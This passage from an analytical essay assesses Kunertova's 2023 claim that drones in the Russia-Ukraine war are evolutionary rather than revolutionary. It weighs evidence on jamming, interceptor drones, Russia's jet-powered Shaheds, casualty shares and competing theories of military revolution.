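Kunertova's rule that defences should cost less than their targets is sensible for a long war, but it can mislead about a single shot. CSIS calculates that Ukraine loses over $600,000 in value whenever it fires a million-dollar NASAMS missile at a one-way attack drone. It seems to reach this figure by subtracting the $350,000 that Russia spends per target struck from the missile's price. Subtracting the drone's $35,000 price instead gives a loss of about $965,000. Neither figure includes the value of what the drone would have destroyed, so the missile may be worth its price if it saves a power station.

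Kunertova did not think jamming could fill the gap alone. Jammers reach 10 km at most, so an army would have to spread them across the whole theatre. A jammer with that range covers about 314 square kilometres, and Ukraine would need more than 1,900 of them to cover its territory, even if their circles could fit together without gaps. NATO countries had promised hundreds. A defender can concentrate jammers around likely targets, but even there, as she also argued, jamming will not reliably stop a weapon that can finish its flight on its own. She wanted a layered defence that combined guns, missiles and electronic measures in one integrated system.

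In early 2023, Ukraine largely lacked cheap defences against small drones at the front, but Kunertova's own essay suggests it had them against the Shahed. She lists machine guns, rifles and jamming among the means by which Ukraine was stopping four drones in five. CSIS adds microphones that detected approaching drones, and mobile gun teams that shared one picture of the sky on their tablets. With such methods, Ukraine kept stopping about 90 per cent as the attacks grew. Russia launched more one-way attack drones from September to December 2024 than in the previous 23 months combined. In *Russian Kamikaze Drone Surge Exposes Europe’s Air Defense Cost Crisis*, Egozi reports a British Defence Intelligence estimate that Russia launched about 55,000 in 2025, five times the 2024 total.

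### Jamming, fibre and autonomy at the front

Kunertova's doubts about jamming held up best over the trenches. Jamming was very effective there at first. Hoffman and colleagues cite an estimate that Ukraine was at one point losing around 10,000 drones a month, mainly to Russian jammers. But Ukrainian units changed radio frequencies, and one expert told them that the Russians would have a countermeasure to a new FPV model within a month or two.

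In early 2024, Russia introduced drones controlled through an optical fibre that trails back to the pilot, so there is no radio link to jam. Most carry 15 to 20 km of fibre, and some have reportedly flown 30 km. The weight of the spool reduces the explosives they can carry or the distance they can fly. Some land beside a road and wait for a vehicle to pass. Ukraine has hung nets over positions to catch the drones.

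Both armies have also added onboard software that can guide a drone over the last stretch after jamming cuts the link. Hoffman and colleagues cite a claim that one or two drones with such guidance can do the work of eight or nine without it. Eight ordinary FPV drones cost $4,000 at their price of $500 each. If two guided drones do the same job, the guidance is worth buying at up to $1,500 a drone. This is a problem for Kunertova's view that numbers matter more than sophistication in a war where nobody controls the sky, because adding guidance to even the cheapest armed drone in the war can replace several unguided ones.

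### Interceptor drones and the Russian response

Interceptor drones eventually gave Ukraine the cheap defence Kunertova had called for. According to Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026), Ukraine linked electric quadcopters to a network of radars, microphones and cameras. Software guided the drones on their final approach, so crews needed less skill.

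The system began to work at scale in the spring of 2026, according to *A war of drones* (2026), an analysis by Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi for the Ukrainian data-journalism site Texty. Interceptor flights rose by nearly 55 per cent between February and March. The number of kills is much less certain. Harasym and colleagues give a total of more than 3,500 by May, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* quotes the then defence minister as saying that interceptors destroyed more than 33,000 in March alone. Both figures cover drones of various types, and neither source explains the gap. The larger figure probably includes many small scout and attack drones near the front, so it should not be treated as a count of Shaheds.

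Other evidence suggests that the interceptors worked. In *Ukrainian industry scrambles to field interceptors against Russian jet drones*, Adamowski (2026) quotes a manager at Grim Tech, a Ukrainian manufacturer, as saying that the interceptors had stopped around 90 per cent of older drones. A manufacturer has an interest in making that claim, but Russia also changed its weapon. According to DroneXL (2026), Ukrainian military intelligence called the jet-powered Geran-4 "a countermeasure against the effectiveness of our interceptor" systems.

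Russia received its first jet-powered drone, the Geran-3, in early 2025, and a Ukrainian colonel told Euromaidan Press that air defences recorded about 180 that year. The Geran-3 flew at 300 to 350 km/h, about twice the speed of the propeller version, and the Geran-4 and Geran-5 are faster. The number of jets rose sharply in the summer of 2026. Harasym and colleagues count about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and a presidential adviser put August's total at more than 2,500 by the 30th.

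Ukraine's fastest interceptors typically reached 300 to 400 km/h, so they could no longer catch their targets reliably. Quwa's *Russia’s Jet Loitering Munition Output Has Overtaken Its Piston Inventory* reports that the overall interception rate fell from about 92 to 87 per cent, which means about 13 drones in every hundred got through instead of eight.

Rates against jets have improved since, according to Ukrainian officials:

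| Period in 2026 | Jets launched | Jets stopped | Other drones stopped | Who gave the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 2,730 | about 55% | not given | President Zelenskyy |
| October | about 3,900 (calculated) | 66% | 89% | General Staff |
| 22–28 November | 1,126 | 77% | 91%, including decoys | General Staff |
| Statement of 6 December | not given | 80% | 95–100% | Commander-in-chief Drapatyi |

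The October launch figure is derived from the official totals. Ukraine stopped 4,859 of 6,473 Shahed-type drones that month, and the separate interception rates for jets and propeller models fit that total only if about 60 per cent of the drones launched were jets. By these figures, roughly 1,200 jets got through in September and 1,300 in October. The number rose even though Ukraine's interception rate improved by 11 points, because Russia launched so many more jets.

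According to Vivdych (2026), *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia’s jet Shaheds in a week*, 255 jet Shaheds and only about 70 other drones got through in the last full week of November. Drapatyi's claimed interception rate of 95 to 100 per cent for ordinary Shaheds is higher than his own General Staff's figure for that week. Single-day rates are even less representative. NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026) reported that record on 30 September, but the average for the month was 55 per cent.

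Official forecasts need the same caution. Myronyshena (2026) reported the prime minister's warning in *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*. Owl Insight's night-time count for November implies about 2,800. Daytime raids explain part of the difference, but even if Russia had kept up the pace of the busy last full week all month, the total would have been only about 4,800.

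### Mass, sophistication and swarms

It is uncertain whether the jets are good value for Russia. Meduza reports estimates that they cost several times as much as the older drones. A jet was about three times as likely as a propeller drone to get through in October, and about two and a half times as likely in late November. It therefore cost Russia less per arrival only if its price, as a multiple of a propeller drone's, was lower than those ratios. Drapatyi's figures imply that a jet is at least four times as likely to get through, so the answer depends on which Ukrainian figures are right. Jets also burn more fuel. The director of one Ukrainian drone firm told Euromaidan Press that they work best at ranges of 200 to 600 km, far less than the Shahed's 2,000 km.

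Russia may gain more from what Ukraine spends on stopping the jets. Stopping one can cost from $2,000 to $4 million, according to the Ukrainian charity quoted in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save* (Mukhina, 2026). Drapatyi said that F-16 fighters accounted for 40 per cent of the jets shot down, and that air-to-air missiles for them were in short supply. Kunertova warned about this kind of expensive defence. Ukraine had largely avoided it in the spring, and its manufacturers are trying to do so again. BlueBird Tech, which is developing a jet-powered interceptor, told Adamowski that costing less than the target is "one of our fundamental design requirements".

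Launching drones in large numbers worked for Russia until Ukraine had a mass-produced countermeasure. Russia then turned to a faster, more complex jet-powered drone instead of relying on ever more of the old model. The jets became a serious threat only when Russia could build them in the thousands. Ukrainian military intelligence put production at roughly 3,000 a month by August. Kunertova was right that numbers are indispensable in a war of attrition, but wrong to treat sophistication as less important, because each side has needed new technology to make its numbers effective again.

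Kunertova distinguishes two kinds of swarm. In a "fake swarm", a term she takes from the analyst Zachary Kallenborn, an army sends many simple drones at once to overwhelm the defence by number, and the drones do not cooperate. In a swarm enabled by artificial intelligence, the drones exchange information and act as a group, for example by changing their approach when some of them are lost. A defender can try to disrupt the communication that, by Kunertova's own account, such a swarm relies on, so her claim that these swarms are immune to jamming is too strong.

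The big raids of 2026, which combine decoys with fast and slow drones, still look like fake swarms. People plan the combination before launch, and it works by giving defenders too many targets to sort in too little time. Autonomy has spread mainly through single machines, such as FPV drones that fly the last few metres without a pilot and interceptors that home in on Shaheds. Ukraine also uses AI to coordinate its defences. AI and electronic warfare help steer incoming drones into narrow corridors where interceptors have a better chance of catching them, though the ABC News report found that the newest jets were straining that method too.

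## How the argument was received and the dispute over a drone revolution

Most people arguing about whether drones have revolutionised war are not responding to Kunertova. A brief search by title found no published rebuttal of her essay, and two later works that cite her research do not discuss its main argument.

Jansen (2024), in *Clearing the Skies*, a student paper for the Canadian Forces College, lists the essay among the references but never cites it in a footnote. The footnotes cite two of Kunertova's other papers, partly for her advice to issue small drones down to the squad. Jansen, a major, was frustrated that Canada's artillery controlled the army's drones. One brigade had put small drones at the top of its lessons from Ukraine in 2023, but its units' requests to buy some all failed. Jansen concluded that drones "can be a game-changer" for the infantry by letting a platoon look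 ahead without waiting for scarce brigade equipment. The wording resembles the phrase Kunertova criticised, but she would have little to object to because Jansen specifies what drones would change.

Hoffman and colleagues cite *Drones Have Boots*, an article Kunertova published in the journal *Contemporary Security Policy* later in 2023, after the *Bulletin* essay. A reader could easily take their citation, "Kunertova 2023", for the essay, but their reference list gives the article. They cite it once on drones as scouts and once for her remark that the war "is clearly changing military thinking about drones and their deployment". They conclude that drones are a military revolution and do not mention that she had called the change evolutionary.

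Longer studies of the same question include Pettyjohn's 2024 report, Renic and Christensen's *Drones, the Russo-Ukrainian War, and the Future of Armed Conflict*, and Rickli and Mantellassi's *The War in Ukraine* (2024). Like Kunertova, Pettyjohn concludes that drones have brought evolution rather than revolution, but the question is so widely discussed that their agreement is no sign of influence.

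### Kunertova's later position

Kunertova has kept her conclusion but changed parts of her argument for it. Goudarzi (2023) interviewed her for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in November 2023, a month after Hamas used small drones in its attack on Israel. Kunertova analysed that attack much as she had analysed the war in Ukraine. The drones disabled communications and surveillance on the border watchtowers, and she argued that they mattered because they were part of a larger assault with rockets and ground forces.

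Kunertova said the United States flew large drones in its campaigns of the 2000s to avoid sending troops, whereas in Ukraine "the driving logic is not to save lives but to reduce cost". This is hard to reconcile with her essay, which praised small drones for keeping soldiers out of danger. Ukraine has both motives. Hoffman and colleagues describe replacing soldiers in direct combat as a Ukrainian goal, because Russia has far more soldiers.

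She also told Goudarzi that training for these drones was "almost nonexistent". That may be true of a soldier learning to fly a hobby quadcopter, but by November 2024 Ukraine's defence ministry had approved more than 30 schools for military drone operators. The schools matter because theorists of military revolutions look for new organisations as well as new weapons.

In 2024, Kunertova and Herzog argued that new technologies transform the fog of war without lifting it, and that drones cannot capture territory. A year later, Kunertova's *Learning the Right Lessons* filled the largest gap in the 2023 essay by describing hobbyist drones as both providing a live view of the battlefield and "becoming ammunition themselves", which covers FPV drones. She credited them with giving armies more effect for their money, but denied that they were a "silver-bullet solution for achieving strategic victories".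 This is clearer than the essay because it specifies what drones would have to achieve to count as game-changers.

### The case for a military revolution

Hoffman and colleagues distinguish two kinds of upheaval. A revolution in military affairs stays within the armed forces, whereas a military revolution also reshapes states and societies, and is much rarer. One well-known list includes only five military revolutions since the seventeenth century: the modern state, the French Revolution with its mass conscription, the Industrial Revolution, the First World War, and nuclear weapons with ballistic missiles.

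They test drones against four criteria that the Pentagon analyst Andrew Krepinevich set out in 1992:

- **Technological change.** Their examples include cheap FPV drones, fibre-optic control and onboard guidance that survives jamming.
- **Military systems evolution**, which means linking separate technologies into networks. Ukraine uses software called Sky Hunter to direct FPV drones against larger Russian drones.
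- **Operational innovation**, or new ways of using the equipment. When Ukraine invaded Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, it jammed Russian scout drones and sent in its own attack drones before the Russians could change frequencies.
- **Organisational adaptation.** In September 2024 Ukraine made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch of the armed forces.

Kursk is the most interesting of these examples because the innovation worked and then stopped working. Ukraine captured about 500 square miles (1,300 square kilometres). Russia later retook most of it with the help of unjammable fibre-optic drones and North Korean troops.

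The evidence also includes interviews with ten Western experts. Two were researchers, one was a journalist, and the rest came from the American, British or Swedish armed forces or American intelligence. Hoffman and colleagues began with people they knew and asked them to suggest others, and they acknowledge that this is a small sample of Western military thinking. The dates of the interviews are inconsistent. A table lists them as taking place between March and July 2025, but Hoffman and colleagues cite a 2024 master's thesis as the source of the quotations, one of which is about a Ukrainian operation on 1 June 2025. The quotations may still be genuine, but readers cannot tell from the article which stage of a fast-changing war each expert was describing.

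A bigger problem is that all four criteria concern armed forces. Meeting them is evidence of a revolution in military affairs, but little evidence that drones have reshaped society, which a military revolution, the larger kind, would require. The article's best evidence of social change is the network of volunteers, charities and private firms that supplies Ukraine's drones. Nine of the ten experts thought crowdfunding had helped the army get them. That is a remarkable way to equip an army, but a much smaller social change than the French Revolution. Hoffman and colleagues also never say how much change each criterion requires, so a long list of innovations was almost bound to meet them.

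### When doctrine stops working

Zagorodnyuk (2026), in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, makes a stronger case for a more modest claim. He was Ukraine's defence minister from 2019 to 2020 and now chairs a security think tank in Kyiv. He does not name Kunertova in the body of the article, but he replies to the kind of argument she makes. He agrees with sceptics that armies still need armour and artillery, but calls this "beside the point" because earlier military revolutions did not make every other weapon redundant either.

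He thinks a revolution occurs when new technology makes established doctrine unreliable, so that an army that keeps fighting in the old way can no longer compete. He does not count railways and the telegraph as revolutions because, although they transformed logistics and command in the nineteenth century, generals could keep the basic logic of their battlefield doctrine.

Zagorodnyuk sees this happening to two central ideas in Western doctrine. NATO planners expect that once an air force has beaten the enemy's aircraft and air defences, troops can move freely below. Over Ukraine, control at one altitude no longer guarantees control at another, so an army could dominate the upper sky while enemy drones flying at a hundred metres still attack its soldiers. Planners also rely on manoeuvre, in which large forces concentrate and move quickly. Drones now find and strike a massed formation before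 it reaches the enemy, which Zagorodnyuk sees as the reason Russia uses tiny assault teams.

Zagorodnyuk's argument about altitude is close to Kunertova's account of the air littoral, but he goes further and argues that air superiority no longer reliably allows an army to move on the ground.

The war in Ukraine cannot fully test that claim, since neither side has had the air superiority that NATO's doctrine assumes. Manoeuvre might have failed there even with far fewer drones. Zagorodnyuk replies that Iran's recent drone attacks on American forces and Gulf states exposed the limits of advanced Western defences. They did, but attacks on bases and infrastructure are poor evidence about whether a Western armoured force with air support could still advance.

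His argument is stronger against the view that drones are a poor country's substitute for proper weapons. The University of Glasgow's *Is Ukraine the future of war?* puts that view well, describing drones as a response to scarcity, in which a £200 consumer model and a grenade temporarily made up for missing artillery shells. Scarcity probably explains why Ukraine began using drones this way, but not why Russia followed. Russia had far more artillery, yet it still planned to make 1.4 million FPV drones in 2024, according to an estimate that Hoffman and colleagues cite.

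Kunertova and Zagorodnyuk therefore disagree less about the battlefield than about what would count as a revolution. In her later work, Kunertova asks whether drones can bring victory, while Zagorodnyuk asks whether armies can still fight as they used to. The answer to both questions can be no, and Fried (2025) comes close to saying so in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, which describes a tactical revolution but doubts its strategic impact because countermeasures are developing so quickly. Zagorodnyuk himself says it remains to be seen whether experts will accept this change as a revolution in military affairs.

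### Casualties and human combat

In 2023 Kunertova wrote that the number of soldiers dying in firefights confirmed "the continued centrality of human, not machine, combat". Later estimates contradict this evidence. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) published an estimate that 70 per cent of casualties in the war are linked to drones. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, a mid-2026 article by Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, puts the share at 75 to 85 per cent in the zone around the front line. If these figures are roughly right, firefights, artillery, mines and bombs together account for no more than 30 per cent of casualties.

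The estimates do not all measure the same thing. A casualty "linked to" a drone could be a soldier hit by a shell that a drone directed. Zagorodnyuk's figure of over 80 per cent covers only the casualties that Ukraine inflicts. The KSE Institute's (2025) figure of 80 to 85 per cent is the share of front-line targets that drones engaged, and those targets can include empty trucks. None of these sources explains how it established the cause of each casualty. Drones' share of casualties can also rise without drones killing more people, for instance if the artillery runs short of shells.

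Zagorodnyuk adds that drone units make up 20 per cent of Ukraine's force. If they cause 80 per cent of the casualties, they inflict 16 times as many per person as the rest of the force. But the rest includes medics, drivers and the infantry, whose job is often to hold a trench and survive. The ratio is a good argument for training more drone pilots, but not for having fewer infantry.

Part of Kunertova's conclusion can hold without her evidence. Zagorodnyuk, who is not a drone sceptic, writes that human operators still provide much of the "intelligence" behind drone warfare, and that fully autonomous weapons often disappoint. When a pilot steers an FPV drone into a trench, the combat is both human and mechanical, so her contrast between the two no longer fits the most common way of killing at the front. People still decide whom to attack and have to hold the ground. But firefights don't account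 for most of the killing now, and given how many shells Russia was firing in 2022, they probably didn't then either.

### The Ukrainian gains of 2026

Horowitz and colleagues also link drones to taking ground, a task Kunertova thought loitering munitions were unsuitable for. They report that Ukraine retook 78 square miles in five days in February 2026, largely because it had scaled up its drone operations, and kept gaining ground through the spring. Ukrainian drones were striking 30 to 100 km behind the front. They hit radar and jamming sites, which made it harder for Russian units to see and stop the next attack, and made some roads that Russia had relied on since 2022 unusable.

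Seventy-eight square miles is about 200 square kilometres, or roughly one three-thousandth of Ukraine. The gains still matter, because Russia had been advancing throughout 2025. It is harder to tell how much drones contributed. Zagorodnyuk reports that in the same month Ukraine restricted Russia's use of Starlink, the American satellite internet service, on long-range drones. This may also have helped, but Horowitz and colleagues do not mention it. They also write that a sea drone sank the *Moskva*, whereas Kunertova and Pettyjohn credit anti-ship missiles, so their other claims about what drones achieved need some caution.

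The advantage has also changed hands quickly. Kirichenko (2025), in *Russia has learned from Ukraine and is now winning the drone war*, gave the lead to Russia only two months before the February gains. By July, Kofman, Massicot and Evans (2026), in *How Ukraine Put Russia on the Backfoot*, were discussing how Ukraine's drones had changed the war's momentum. That summer, Russia's jet-powered drones began getting past Ukraine's interceptors. Kunertova could fairly say that drones have not decided the war, since the lead keeps changing. Zagorodnyuk would reply that the speed of these reversals is itself new. Ukrainian units now modify their drones in weeks or days, and he regards the ability to adapt that fast as a source of military power in its own right.

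Horowitz and colleagues do not expect the gains to end the war. They think the probability of a settlement may not have changed, because President Putin will accept nothing less than the end of an independent Ukraine. But they think drones are making it easier for Ukraine to keep defending itself. Kunertova didn't consider this use separately in 2023, and it may be where drones have mattered most. An outnumbered and outgunned country can gain a great deal from a weapon that only prevents defeat. This use would also support her description of drones as "necessary" better than anything in the essay does.

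### Can anyone refute "it depends on the game"?

A sceptic could object that no evidence would ever count against Kunertova's thesis. If drones fail at one task, she can point to another at which they succeed, and the thesis survives either way. The objection is fair if people choose the task after seeing the result. It loses most of its force if they name the task first and say what would prove them wrong. Her judgements from 2023 allow this, although she did not set them out in this form:

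| Task | Kunertova's judgement | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Directing artillery | Small drones help a great deal | Guns with drones are no faster or more accurate than guns without them |
| Bombing a defended front | Large drones contribute little | Large drones keep hitting targets while air defences are working |
| Capturing territory | Loitering munitions cannot do it | Machines repeatedly take and hold positions without soldiers |
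| Spreading fear in cities | Heavy drone losses matter little to Moscow | Russia stops the raids because too few drones get through |

The title of Kunertova's essay describes a method, which is to judge drones separately for each task, and the claims that come out of it can be wrong. The method has a weakness because it would miss how the tasks affect one another. Kunertova notes that the Shahed raids use up Ukraine's limited stock of air-defence missiles. A missile fired over Kyiv cannot protect troops in the east, so a campaign of terror against cities can also help the Russian army at the front.

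The objection is much stronger against her verdict that drones are "evolutionary". She called them that because drones were already doing the same tasks in the 1960s. By that standard, almost nothing a drone does could be revolutionary. Even bombing without a pilot is old, since Austria, as she told Goudarzi, was flying incendiary balloons over Venice in the nineteenth century. Her own figures for artillery would mean a six- to tenfold gain in speed, and since she still counted that as evolution, a hundredfold gain would have to count as evolution too.

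Scale can matter more than this test allows. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, argues that cheap drones have transformed war through sheer mass, and draws partly on Lanchester's laws, which are simple mathematical models of attrition. In the best known of them, a force's fighting strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units, so doubling the number is worth as much as quadrupling each unit's effectiveness. The model assumes that surviving units keep shooting, so it fits FPV drones badly, because they explode on their targets. Davis also uses Hughes's salvo equations, which describe missile exchanges between warships and suit single-use weapons better. To answer this kind of argument, Kunertova would have to say how large a change in speed or numbers would count as a revolution, and her essay gives no figure.
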